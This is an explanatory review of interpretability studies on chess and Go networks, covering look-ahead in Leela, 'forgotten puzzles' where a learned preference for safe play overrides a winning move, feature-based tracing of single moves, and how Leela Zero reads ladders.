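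They ran this test only on puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the third move, so that there were later moves to work out. In 60% of them, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces or a random square had little effect. The heads for piece movement presumably also do many simpler jobs, such as finding which pieces are under attack now, but those jobs don't explain why the damage depends on the square and piece type of a future move.

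These measurements used the policy head. The researchers repeated them with the value head's win probability and got similar results, so the information about later moves affects Leela's evaluation of the position as well as its choice of move.

### Reading the third move with a probe

L12H12 compares the activations on two squares to decide how much information to pass between them. Jenner and colleagues built a probe of the same form. It takes the target square of the first move, t, which they read from the policy head's output, and gives every square y on the board a score:

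score(y) = (U h_y)ᵀ (V h_t) + c

Here h_y and h_t are the activations on the two squares at a given layer, 768 numbers each. U and V are matrices of learned weights that reduce each list to 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each list of activations separately. The probe predicts that the third move will land on the square with the highest score. A second probe of the same kind then uses the landing square to predict which square the piece will come from.

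The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the landing square rose through most of the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached 15%, compared with the 1.6% expected from picking one of the 64 squares at random. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear line. An ordinary position with several reasonable replies would have no single right answer for a probe to find.

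Jenner told Filan (2024), in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. Subtracting the direction it finds often spoils Leela's play, but so do random changes of similar size. The patching and ablation results are more robust, though connecting them to look-ahead takes some argument. Jenner also said that the effects are large but inconsistent. A small intervention often lowers the probability of the correct move from 50 or 60% to about 10%, but in some puzzles it has no effect. The team could explain many of those cases afterward, but Jenner acknowledged that others might not be persuaded.

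The findings hold outside the original set. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats the patching, ablation and probing on 8,648 puzzles that Leela solves at an intermediate layer but gets wrong in its output. It reports similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects.

### Five and seven moves ahead

Cruz extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' turns. Seven moves are therefore four by the player and three by the opponent, which a chess player would call a four-move combination. About 2,200 puzzles were long enough to test the seventh move.

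Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice belongs to the set 112, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In the set 123, all three moves land on different squares. In five-move puzzles, the effect of patching the final move's target square varies greatly between sets. It is strong in 11223, where the player sacrifices a piece, sacrifices again on another square, and then plays a final move on a third. It is moderate in 11234, where the opponent captures the first piece and every later move lands on a new square. It almost disappears in 11233, where the fifth move captures the piece that the opponent has just moved.

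The same ordering appears at different depths. A future move matters most if the opponent has just captured the piece the player last moved, less if the opponent's reply went elsewhere, and least if the move captures the piece that just replied. Cruz found this for the third and fifth moves, and to some extent for the seventh. The attention head L12H12 also follows this ordering. In some five-move puzzles it carries information directly from the fifth move's target square to the first's, and in some seven-move puzzles it does so faintly from the seventh's. Leela therefore seems to reuse one mechanism at several depths rather than having learned a separate one for each. Cruz lists exceptions, such as the set 12334, where the head should mainly carry information about the fifth move but carries information about the third.

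Leela's look-ahead seems to reach its limit at about seven moves. Patching the seventh move's target square has only a small effect, and a probe for that square does only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. Cruz's summary that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead is accurate, but most of the evidence concerns the third move and some kinds of fifth move.

Probes also predicted the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although patching the squares of those moves had no clear direct effect. The probes were less accurate on the opponent's second reply than on the player's own move after it. So the network represents the replies somewhere, perhaps in a form that patching one square at a time doesn't disturb.

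Leela's mechanisms also depend on how the line ends. Attention head L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, matters more in long lines that don't. In three-move puzzles where all the target squares differ, no single head matters much. The mechanisms are therefore less uniform than one general procedure for following moves.

### One line or several?

Jenner and colleagues tested only whether Leela represents the best line. A network could look ahead in this way without having learned to search, by following one promising line and falling back on some generally safe move if that line ended badly.

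Cruz looked for signs of a second line in 609 puzzles where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each first move had a fairly predictable continuation, and the first and third moves of the two lines landed on four different squares. Cruz excluded checkmates because Leela seems to process them differently. Patching the third move's target square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The attention head L12H12 seemed to carry information back along each line separately.

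This is good evidence that Leela can represent two continuations in the same forward pass, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to 100%, so anything that lowers the probability of one of two leading moves will raise that of the other, even if the network scored each line independently. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports parallel reasoning in Leela, using a decomposition into sparse features.

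An informal experiment that Jenner described to Filan comes closer to showing that the network compares lines of play. The team set up positions in which either of two first moves starts a winning attack. When they interfered with one of the moves, the value head still gave White a high chance of winning. When they interfered with both, the evaluation fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. One would expect this if the evaluation depended on the better of the two lines, as it would in a search. But the team tried this in only a handful of positions, could not easily find more automatically, and never published the results.

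### Could a store of patterns leave the same traces?

All of this might also fit a network that has learned a very large number of patterns, each several moves long. Such a network could begin by learning that a knight sacrifice on g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a White piece controls g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. Over millions of games, training would add exceptions, such as when a Black knight on g2 guards h4 or a Black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check. The network would end up playing the sacrifice at the right moments without ever working through the moves that follow.

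It would also pass Jenner and colleagues' tests. The pattern only works if the rook can safely use h4, so the network needs information about h4, and patching that square would disrupt its choice of move. Some attention head would have to carry that information to g6. A probe could also detect the rook's arrival on h4, because that is part of the pattern. On this view, the experiments show that the network has the necessary information, which Leela's correct answer already implied, but they don't show how it arrived at that answer.

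The two accounts make different predictions about unfamiliar positions. Suppose the training games never contained a bishop dropping back to block this mate. A network that works through the line could combine what it learned elsewhere about how bishops move and how pieces block checks, and reject the sacrifice. A network that relies on stored patterns would have no condition about that bishop, so it would play the sacrifice. The difference matters more for deep combinations, because the number of possible positions grows so fast with depth that nearly every long combination is new.

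If the network calculates, it should also solve longer mates less often, because each further move is another chance for error, and its confidence should fall along with its success. If it relies on patterns, success should depend on how natural the first move looks, and the length of the line might hardly matter.

A critic of the look-ahead interpretation tested Leela on composed chess problems, which are often deliberately unlike positions from games. Leela's first choice was right in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, and it did better on longer mates than on shorter ones. When its first choice was right, the value head estimated White's chance of winning at about 40%, however long the mate was. When its first choice was wrong, the estimate was about 30%. A person's confidence would jump on finding a forced win, but Leela's estimate did not. If White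 had far less material, the estimate was near zero even when the policy head had picked the winning move.

Jenner replied that these problems are probably too hard to show what Leela can do. A network can choose a winning move because it looks like a natural move, without computing why it wins, and the value head's evaluation would then not be expected to change. The original study's filters were meant to prevent this by removing puzzles whose solution a weak network also found plausible and requiring Leela to find the later moves too. Jenner predicted that on the composed problems the weak network would often give the right first move a fair probability, that Leela would often go wrong later in the line, and that patching would have smaller effects. These predictions are easy to test. So far, the critic's experiment shows that Leela can solve many problems without detecting the win, which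 is compatible with look-ahead in other positions.

More recent figures don't settle how far ahead these networks look. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports that a newer Leela network solves 77% of its mate-in-four puzzles without search, compared with 93.9% of a general set of 100,000 puzzles. A mate in four takes seven moves in Cruz's count, the depth at which Cruz could barely detect a trace of the last move. The 77% success rate suggests that the network doesn't need to represent the last move clearly to choose the first one. However, the comparison is loose because the newer network is stronger than the one Cruz studied and the puzzles are different.

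### Where the two accounts meet

Part of the disagreement is about words. Jenner and colleagues claim only look-ahead. Jenner told Filan that they would have liked to find a clear search tree but had to settle for this broader notion. They can't tell whether Leela starts from a desirable checkmate and prepares for it, or tries out candidate moves and evaluates what follows. Under the broader notion, a stored pattern would count as look-ahead if it included the rook's later arrival on h4 and affected the choice of the knight move.

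Jenner has also argued that the difference between pattern recognition and calculation is one of degree. A network could learn the knight sacrifice for these exact squares. It could learn a version that also works on the other side of the board, with the king on a8. More generally, it could learn that a pawn in front of the king doesn't protect g6 if capturing there opens a fatal file, which would also cover captures by pieces other than knights. Each step replaces many stored cases with one reusable computation, and further steps eventually lead to a general procedure for following moves. Jenner put Leela somewhere in the middle and thought most of its weights probably store knowledge and patterns.

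The critic replied that a broader pattern is still a pattern. Calculation can establish that a combination works even if nothing like it has come up before, and, the critic argued, no experiment on Leela had tested whether the network could do this. This seems right, but Cruz's results make it less likely that Leela relies only on a collection of separate patterns. Thousands of unrelated patterns would be unlikely to all pass their information through L12H12, and to do so in similar ways for the third and fifth moves. On the other hand, the mechanism is sensitive to whether the opponent captures and whether the line ends in checkmate, as one would expect if it grew out of common tactical patterns. Cruz doesn't claim to have settled whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

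The evidence does support the narrower claim that, in many hard tactical positions, Leela's choice depends on a representation of its own next move in the winning line. It is much less certain how much this contributes to Leela's overall strength, and Jenner thought it quite plausible that the contribution is small. Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of their network on puzzles alone. The copy made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost about 260 Elo points, so skill at combinations is at least partly separate from overall playing strength.

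This kind of look-ahead offers little new to a player hoping to learn from Leela. The lines are short by human standards, and the puzzles have known solutions. Strong players would see the sacrifice on g6 almost at once because they have met the pattern many times. If players can learn anything from the network, it is more likely to come from how it evaluates quiet positions, which these experiments deliberately excluded.

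### An experiment that could decide it

The most direct test would control the network's training data. Researchers could train a new network after removing every game in which a retreating bishop blocks a mate on the h-file, while keeping games in which bishops block other checks. They would then test it on the knight sacrifice with a Black bishop on d2. If the network still rejected the sacrifice, and patching showed that this depended on activations on h6, where the bishop would land, stored patterns would be a poor explanation. If it sacrificed the knight anyway, the look-ahead would seem to be tied to familiar cases. Leela's code and training data are public, so the main obstacle is the cost of training a network from scratch.

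The missing material would have to be neither too narrow nor too broad. If researchers removed only a few exact positions, a network that relies on patterns could still handle them using near-identical ones. If they removed all bishop blocks, even a network capable of look-ahead might never learn that defence. They would probably need to test several versions to see how far the ability extends beyond what the network was trained on.

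Testing existing networks on unusual positions is easier but less conclusive. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) found in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* that a 270-million-parameter chess transformer followed the rules in positions very different from its training data and chose good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. So at least some chess networks do more than recall whole positions. But these moves could come from broad heuristics as well as from look-ahead, and telling which would require patching or ablation on the same positions.

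Another approach would be to replace the representation of a future move, such as a rook landing on h4, with that of another specific move. If Leela then chose the first move that prepares for the new one, it would be basing its current move on the future move it represents. The interventions so far mostly show that Leela gets worse when researchers remove or corrupt something in the network. Jenner told Filan that the team had no result in which adding a direction from the probe made Leela change its first move in this way.

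## Why does a network find the winning move and then not play it?

Jenner and colleagues looked for look-ahead in puzzles that Leela solves. In thousands of the puzzles it gets wrong, the right move ranks first at some middle layer, then drops back before the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found these cases while asking a broader question in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, whether a network refines its answer smoothly from layer to layer. Their revised version of November 2026, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, concentrates on these cases, which it calls forgotten puzzles. It argues that Leela calculates the winning line and that a learned preference for safe play then overrides the result.

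### Stopping the network early

The researchers used the logit lens, a technique from work on language models, to find out which move Leela would choose if it stopped at a given layer. (Logits are the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities.) The lens sends a middle layer's activations to the policy head as if they were the final layer's output. *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* describes the same technique on another chess network, Maia 3.

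In many language models, each layer adds its result to a running total and otherwise leaves the total alone, so a researcher can take the total at any depth and pass it to the output. This method has to be modified for Leela, which rescales the total after every addition, because the policy head was trained on activations that had gone through all of the rescaling. The researchers therefore ran the activations through the remaining layers, keeping the rescaling but setting everything those layers would have added to zero. The policy head then read all 64 squares as usual. This procedure needs no training. A common alternative trains a decoder to reproduce the network's final output from its middle layers, but that would tend to hide the disagreements the researchers wanted to study.

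A reading from a middle layer could still be meaningless, so they tested the readings in games of chess. Each version of Leela, stopped at the input or after one of its layers, played every other version from 200 standard openings, once with each colour. The 15 layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.

| Leela stopped after | Elo in the tournament |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
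| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Full network | 2,268 |

These ratings use the tournament's own scale, so they cannot be compared with Leela's Lichess rating. They rise quickly up to layer 5, hardly change until about layer 10, and then climb steeply. The final layer alone adds about 600 points.

The steep climb reflects changes in how the layers rank the moves, rather than growing confidence in a move chosen earlier. Up to about layer 12, each layer's ranking bears little resemblance to the final one, while the spread of probability over the moves stays about the same. In one puzzle that Leela solves, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3. At the input, the top-ranked moves are queen moves of almost any kind. The early layers rank captures highest. The knight sacrifice first ranks top at layer 6,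 but at layers 9 and 10 it ranks below a queen check that loses the queen, and at layer 12 it ranks below a rook move. It returns to the top at layer 13 and ends with a probability of 88%. Most of the top-ranked moves that Leela discards are ones a beginner might try.

### Solutions that disappear

A puzzle counts as forgotten if the right first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the output. The researchers also applied filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, which remove puzzles that a weak network can solve easily. Finally, they kept only puzzles in which Leela gives each of the player's later moves a probability of at least 50% once the earlier moves have been played, which shows that it can follow the winning line after the first move. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The same filters yield 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves, so forgetting is not rare.

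In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. This is weaker evidence of caution than it looks, because this kind of filtering also leaves mostly sacrifices among the puzzles that Leela solves. The moves Leela plays instead are better evidence. The solution nearly always starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, but in 68.3% of cases Leela plays a quiet move.

The value head seems to contradict that choice. When it evaluates the positions that follow each move, it rates the one after the right move higher in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. But both heads miss the win in the puzzle position itself, so Leela is not finding the win and then rejecting it. Before anyone has moved, the value head gives the player an average winning chance of only 21.6% and rates a draw as the most likely result. The winning chance rises to 75.6% after the right move, when the line is one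 move shorter and the sacrifice has already been made.

### The look-ahead still runs

In the paper's main example, Black has a mate in two. The queen takes on f1 with check, White recaptures, and a rook mates on d1. The queen capture's probability is 60% at layer 11 and 88% at layer 12, then falls to 31% at layer 13 and 5.8% in the output. Leela's output favors retreating the queen to c8, a losing move whose probability rises from less than 0.1% at layer 12 to 37% in the output.

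The attention head L12H12, which carries information back from later moves in the puzzles Leela solves, does so here too. The researchers zeroed the single entry that links d1, where the rook will give mate, to f1, where the queen lands. The probability of the right move in the output fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. In log odds, the drop is

ln(0.058/0.942) − ln(0.010/0.990) = −2.79 − (−4.60) = 1.81

or 1.79 with the unrounded probabilities. The odds of the right move shrink to about a sixth of what they were. Even the small probability that survives in the output therefore depends on information about the mate.

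In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, cutting this one entry has a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 entries together. Probes predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved ones.

But a middle layer can also rank the right move first without any look-ahead. In the example, the queen capture on f1 already ranked first after layer 0, which is far too early for look-ahead. Four queen captures, including the right move, shared 98% of the probability there. The forgotten puzzles might be positions where a crude bias toward captures happens to favor the right move, and later layers correct that bias.

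To estimate how often look-ahead was needed, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the entry in L12H12 removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other entries instead. Cutting both that entry and the matching one in a second head, L13H3, raised the share to 44.4%. These figures are minimums because the information can travel by other routes. Luck therefore can't explain all of the puzzles, but it could still explain many of them.

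### Pushing against caution

If a preference for safety causes the forgetting, that preference should grow stronger towards the end of the network, and weakening it should bring the solutions back. The researchers tested the first prediction on 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, using Stockfish 8's evaluation terms to measure how each layer's preferred moves would change the position. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. From about layer 11, the preference shifts towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

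For the second prediction they used steering. They calculated which small change in a layer's activations would most increase the full network's preference for a given concept, and averaged the answer over all 64 squares and 10,000 ordinary positions. This gives a direction v of 768 numbers, scaled to length 1. While Leela works on a puzzle, they change the activations h on every square to

h′ = h + α · m · v

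where m is the average size of the activations at that layer and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes against the concept.

The best setting, α = −0.5 at layer 13, made Leela give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It raised the solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, as Leela solved 519 puzzles it had missed and missed 129 it had solved. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, a separate collection that was not used to choose the setting. Fifty random directions helped much less. Most interventions on Leela's look-ahead had only damaged its play, so one that improves it is stronger evidence that the researchers have found something the network uses.

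It is less clear that the steering works only by removing an override. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, but also solved 34.4% of those that Leela had not solved at any layer. Together with the totals, these percentages imply that about 240 of the 519 gains were puzzles for which the network had no earlier solution to restore. Part of the effect may be a general shift toward bolder play. This helps on puzzles because each one has a winning move to find, but even there the steering also produced 129 losses.

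The researchers tested one version of this objection, that the safety terms are just labels for captures, checks and other types of move. Concepts that separate these types well tend to make better steering directions. But three of the four safety terms worked better than that tendency predicts, and the opponent's threats stood out most among all 31 concepts tested.

Another experiment suggests that caution suppresses the right move mostly in the last layer. Steering at layer 2 works almost as well as steering at layer 13, but it doesn't seem to help Leela calculate better from the start. In the forgotten puzzles that it recovers, the right move does about as well in the middle layers as it does without steering, and three quarters of the move's gain in log odds comes in the final layer.

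### What training would have asked for

Training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. The policy head learns to copy the visit shares of MCTS, so the researchers checked whether the search also favoured the quiet move. They ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings used in Leela's training. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the right move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

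The puzzle positions probably never came up in training, since they come from human games and Leela trained on its own. On this account, the final layer learned a rule that usually works, such as "don't give up the queen", and applies it to unfamiliar positions where it is wrong. But the final layer also corrects mistakes. Among the puzzles that Leela solves, layer 13 ranks the right move first in only 76.7%, and the final layer corrects the rest. Removing the final layer would let Leela play some sacrifices it now rejects, but would make it much weaker overall.

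In actual play, MCTS corrects most of these errors. The complete engine finds the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles with 8 visits and in 97.8% with 800. When the search tries the sacrifice, the value head gives the resulting position a high evaluation, which leads the search to visit that move more.

### Override or compromise?

The evidence for learned caution is good, but "override" may suggest that Leela is surer of the solution than it usually is. Across the forgotten puzzles, the median probability of the right move is 26% at layer 13 and 16% in the output. The drop from 88% in the main example is among the most extreme. In another example, a queen sacrifice that forces mate gets a probability of 35.99%, just below the 36.12% for a pawn move. Many cases look more like a compromise between an uncertain calculation and a general rule, with slightly too much weight on the rule. The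 value head's low estimate before the sacrifice also fits this interpretation.

In most forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the final layer's attention heads pass information between squares. It loses first place in the next step, which processes each square separately, but nobody has yet worked out how. "Safety" is also the researchers' own grouping of terms that people wrote for Stockfish, and it covers only what changes after a single move, so Leela's version of caution could be quite different. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they examined, but did the ablation and steering on only one network.

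The output of a single forward pass can understate what the network has worked out. If Leela rejects a sacrifice, its layers may still contain the line that makes the sacrifice work, and a player who copied its first choices would learn to avoid such sacrifices even when they win. Searching the middle layers for better ideas doesn't help much, since they play at around 1,000 Elo on the tournament's scale and most of the moves they favour deserve to be dropped. The researchers knew the answers to these puzzles beforehand, but with an unfamiliar idea they would need MCTS or a strong player to tell whether the network had dropped a solution or a mistake.

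## Can the reasoning behind a single move be traced through the whole network?

The experiments on Leela described so far concern single parts of the network, such as the attention head L12H12 or the steering direction that brings back overridden solutions. A full account of a move would include every important step between the position and the choice. Lin and colleagues attempted such an account for BT4, a 15-layer Leela network that, without using search, won all five of its games against a player rated over 2100.

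Tracing a move is difficult mainly because a network's basic units rarely have a single meaning. Each layer of Leela first uses attention to pass information between squares, then processes each square separately with a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The MLP's units, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, apparently because the network represents more properties than it has neurons. Lin and colleagues therefore trained stand-ins for the attention and the MLP in each layer, using units that are easier to interpret.

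### Stand-ins for the layers

The stand-in for an MLP is a transcoder, a tool that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, applied to language models. It receives the same input x as the MLP (in BT4, the 1,024 activations on one square) and computes

z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

The first line turns the input into 16,384 numbers, one for each sparse feature, and sets all but the 30 largest to zero. The second line multiplies each remaining feature's fixed vector by how active the feature is, then adds the results to get the output, ŷ. Training adjusts the weights until ŷ is close to the MLP's real output. Because only 30 features can be active on a square, each tends to represent something fairly specific.

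Attention heads have a similar problem, as He, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. One head can do several jobs, and several heads can share one job. Their solution, low-rank sparse attention, replaces a layer's heads with thousands of simpler units, each of which passes a single number between squares:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_V · x_j)

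Here w_V · x_j measures how strongly square j has the property that the unit responds to, and A_ij sets how much square i takes from square j. The sum z_i is the unit's activation on square i, where the unit adds a fixed vector scaled by z_i. A researcher can split the sum into its terms to see which squares the activation came from. Lin and colleagues gave each attention layer 16,384 of these units, with 30 active per square, and treated them as sparse features too. They trained both kinds of stand-in on 800 million squares from 12.5 million positions.

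### Checking what the features stand for

To label a feature, the researchers looked at the squares where it was most active and wrote a rule describing what those squares had in common. A program then measured how often the feature's activations fit the rule (precision) and how often the feature was active on squares that fit the rule (recall).

| Rule for the feature's squares | Precision | Recall |
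|---|---|---|
| The player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| Squares that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares that an enemy rook covers along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Squares where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Low recall may only mean that the rule is too broad. The rook feature could respond to one kind of coverage while other features handle the rest. The mate feature's low precision is a bigger problem, because a third of its activations don't fit the label.

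Three chess players, rated over 2100, 2000 and 1000, also scored how consistent each feature's activations looked, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and raw neurons 2.05. The players saw the attention features without the squares those features drew on, so that all three types would look alike. This may have lowered the attention features' score.

The researchers selected the features in the table because they were interpretable. Monroe and colleagues sampled less selectively from a network that uses Chessformer, the design that raised Leela's strength by over 100 Elo points. They trained a transcoder on two layers and annotated the first features in each, whose order is arbitrary. Of the 38 features they describe, they could not interpret six and only partly understood a seventh. The others include an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, and a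 square where a pawn could advance to attack a bishop. Each activation belongs to one square, which helped them understand features that were unclear from the whole board. However, these features come from an early version of Maia-3, which predicts human moves, and not from the strong Leela network, so they are a poor place to look for ideas that humans lack.

Even a component with a large, well-measured effect can be mislabeled. In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3*, Litman (2026) re-examined an attention head in a small version of Maia-3 that had seemed to detect knight forks. Removing it sharply lowered the scores of these forks, while removing any other head in the same layer hardly changed them. But removing it barely affected pawn forks, and it raised the scores of pointless knight moves that threatened nothing. Litman concluded that the head grades knight moves in general and grades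 forks highest.

### Building a pathway

Lin and colleagues call their account of a move a reasoning pathway. To build one, they take each feature that is active in the position, subtract its contribution from the network's activations, and let the rest of the forward pass run as usual. The feature's effect is the change in the move's probability:

effect = P(move, feature suppressed) − P(move)

In the main case, the researchers kept the 200 features with the largest effects. They then suppressed each one again and drew a link between it and any later feature whose activation changed by more than 10%. They grouped related features by hand so that a person could follow the diagram.

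The approach comes from *Circuit Tracing*, a study of language models that followed the computation through a replacement model. Lin and colleagues use the stand-ins to choose what to suppress, so an error in a stand-in can hide or blur a step, but they measure the resulting changes in probability in Leela itself.

### A mate in one that comes second

In the main case, White can give checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen from h3. The bishop on d3 protects the queen, and Black's rook on f7 can't recapture because Black's knight on g7 is in the way. BT4 gives the mating move only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture on g7 at 35.8% and just ahead of a queen capture on d7 at 26.1%. BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, so such failures are rare.

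The pathway for the mate includes three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Cutting that connection in all three lowered the move's probability only from 28.8% to 23.4%, while subtracting double each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that the network spreads information about the bishop over several layers, so that no single feature is essential. The three features' output vectors do point in similar directions, so they write nearly the same information. But subtracting double a contribution reverses it instead of just removing it, so the fall to 0.7% exaggerates how much the mate normally depends on these features.

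The evidence about the rook is stronger. One feature marks the squares that an enemy rook covers along its rank, and here it is active on g7 but not on h7. The researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too. The probability of the mate fell to 9.3%, and several later features for queen attacks on h7 switched off. A network that uses the feature to check whether the queen can safely capture should respond this way.

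The pawn on g2 plays no part in the mate, but it has by far the largest effect. BT4 gives the mate 91.7% when the pawn is removed, and 90.6% when the pawn stays but the one feature that marks it is suppressed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overcaution. The pawn protects the queen on h3, and suppressing its feature also weakens a later feature linked to whether the queen is protected in an exchange. They argue that the pawn normally makes White's position look secure, which makes the network less responsive to an immediate win. That would resemble the caution Sandmann and colleagues found in another Leela network.

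Their explanation covers only a small part of the effect. When they pushed directly against the queen-exchange feature, the probability of the mate rose by 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 for the pawn feature. If the network had simply become more likely to move an unprotected queen, the queen capture on d7 should have become more likely too, but its probability fell from 26.1% to 0.3%. The pawn feature clearly affects the final choice, but most of the path between them has not been traced.

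One of the briefer cases is the knight sacrifice on g6 that Jenner and colleagues used as their main example. The pathway contains a cluster of features for a rook attack on h4, and an attention feature in the last layer that carries this information back to g6. The finding therefore holds in a second Leela network and with a different method.

### Separate computations for separate moves

Lin and colleagues also used the pathways to test whether the network computes its candidate moves together or separately. They listed the 100 most influential features for each of the two most probable moves in a position, then divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. The overlap averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features, compared with 0.17% for features picked at random. It was 1.63% when the first move led by at least 80 percentage points in probability,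 and 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

They also measured how much suppressing one feature changed later ones. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, later features in the same move's pathway changed by 67.1% on average, while those in the other move's pathway changed by only 1.8%. The two computations are therefore largely independent.

Some of this separation follows from Leela's design, because the policy head reads only a move's starting and landing squares. In the later layers, the influential features do gather on those two squares. The result fits Cruz's evidence that Leela can represent two lines in one forward pass. But it isn't evidence of learned search, since a network that scored each move independently would show the same separation.

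### What the pathways leave out

The stand-ins account for more than 60% of the variation in every layer's output, but in the worst cases they miss a large part of it. The fit is poorest for attention in the middle layers, which is unfortunate because look-ahead depends on attention to pass information between squares.

A pathway also includes only a small fraction of the features the stand-ins capture. With 30 features active on each of 64 squares, in each of 15 MLPs and 15 attention layers, a position can have 57,600 active features. Keeping 200 of them makes the diagram readable but leaves out about 99.7%. Suppressing features one at a time also underestimates the importance of any feature that has a backup, as the bishop example suggests.

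Work on language models raises a further doubt about whether transcoder features are part of the network's computation or products of the transcoder. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that around half of the feature activations in later layers came from features that closely matched a single neuron. Those features reappeared when the transcoder was retrained. The rest varied more between training runs and matched the original layer's computation less well. In chess, the players' low scores for raw neurons suggest that the transcoders add something, but retraining Leela's transcoders would show which features are stable.

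Lin and colleagues worked through one case in detail and a few others more briefly, mostly for moves with a probability above 25%. People had to label the features because language models could not do so reliably. Many positions provide evidence that moves have separate computations, but the explanations of why Leela prefers a move are based on only a handful.

### The same move at different skill settings

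The components behind a move can also change while the position and the network's weights stay the same. Maia-3, like Maia-2, takes a player's rating as an input. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (September 2026), Litman raised this setting from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, and at each step removed every one of the network's 128 attention heads in turn. The size of the change in a move's score gives each head a weight m, and the average depth of the computation is

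depth = Σ (layer × m) / Σ m

For knight forks of king and queen, the average moved 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper. For each piece, it moved deeper at all 18 steps. One head in an early layer contributed about the same at every setting, while the combined contribution of two deeper heads grew to 30% of the total effect for knight forks at the highest rating.

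The puzzles don't support the idea that a stronger player's moves need deeper layers because they involve looking further ahead. The extra shift for a solution, compared with another good move in the same position, was no larger for mates in three than for mates in one. Even blunders shifted 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper, although they became less probable as the rating rose.

A network that plays weakly at a low rating setting can still contain the information needed to play well. *Playing Dumb* studied positions where the earlier network Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate at every rating. The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, with a separate version for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%, so the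 activations behind the bad moves already contained enough information to find good ones. Each version did poorly on positions that involved other concepts, so the retraining did not produce a stronger all-round player.

### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

In Go, researchers have tried to trace a single tactic, the ladder, instead of a whole move. A ladder begins when one player threatens to capture some stones by filling their last liberty. The defender extends the group by one stone, the attacker threatens it again from the other side, and the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of room and loses the whole group. But if another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, lies on the path, the group can connect to it and escape. The ladder breaker may be far from where the ladder starts.

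According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), ladders and cyclic groups are known weaknesses of Go programs, though beginners learn ladders early. KataGo avoids the problem with ladders because a conventional algorithm works them out and supplies the results to the network as input features (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). Leela Zero has no such input, so its network has to work out ladders itself.

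A 2023 study of Leela Zero used 50 pairs of boards that were identical except for a ladder breaker. The policy head typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% without the breaker and about 3% with it. Leela Zero has 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and a channel holds one number for every point on the board. The researchers copied activations from the boards with a breaker into the runs without one. Copying only channel 118 in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the breaker's effect, measured in log probability. The next most important channel produced 15.7%.

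In Leela Zero, information can travel at most two board points per layer in each direction. In the example studied most closely, the breaker needed at least four layers to affect the ladder move, and channel 118 responded to the breaker about as soon as that limit allowed. Leela Zero therefore does not seem to play the ladder out one move at a time.

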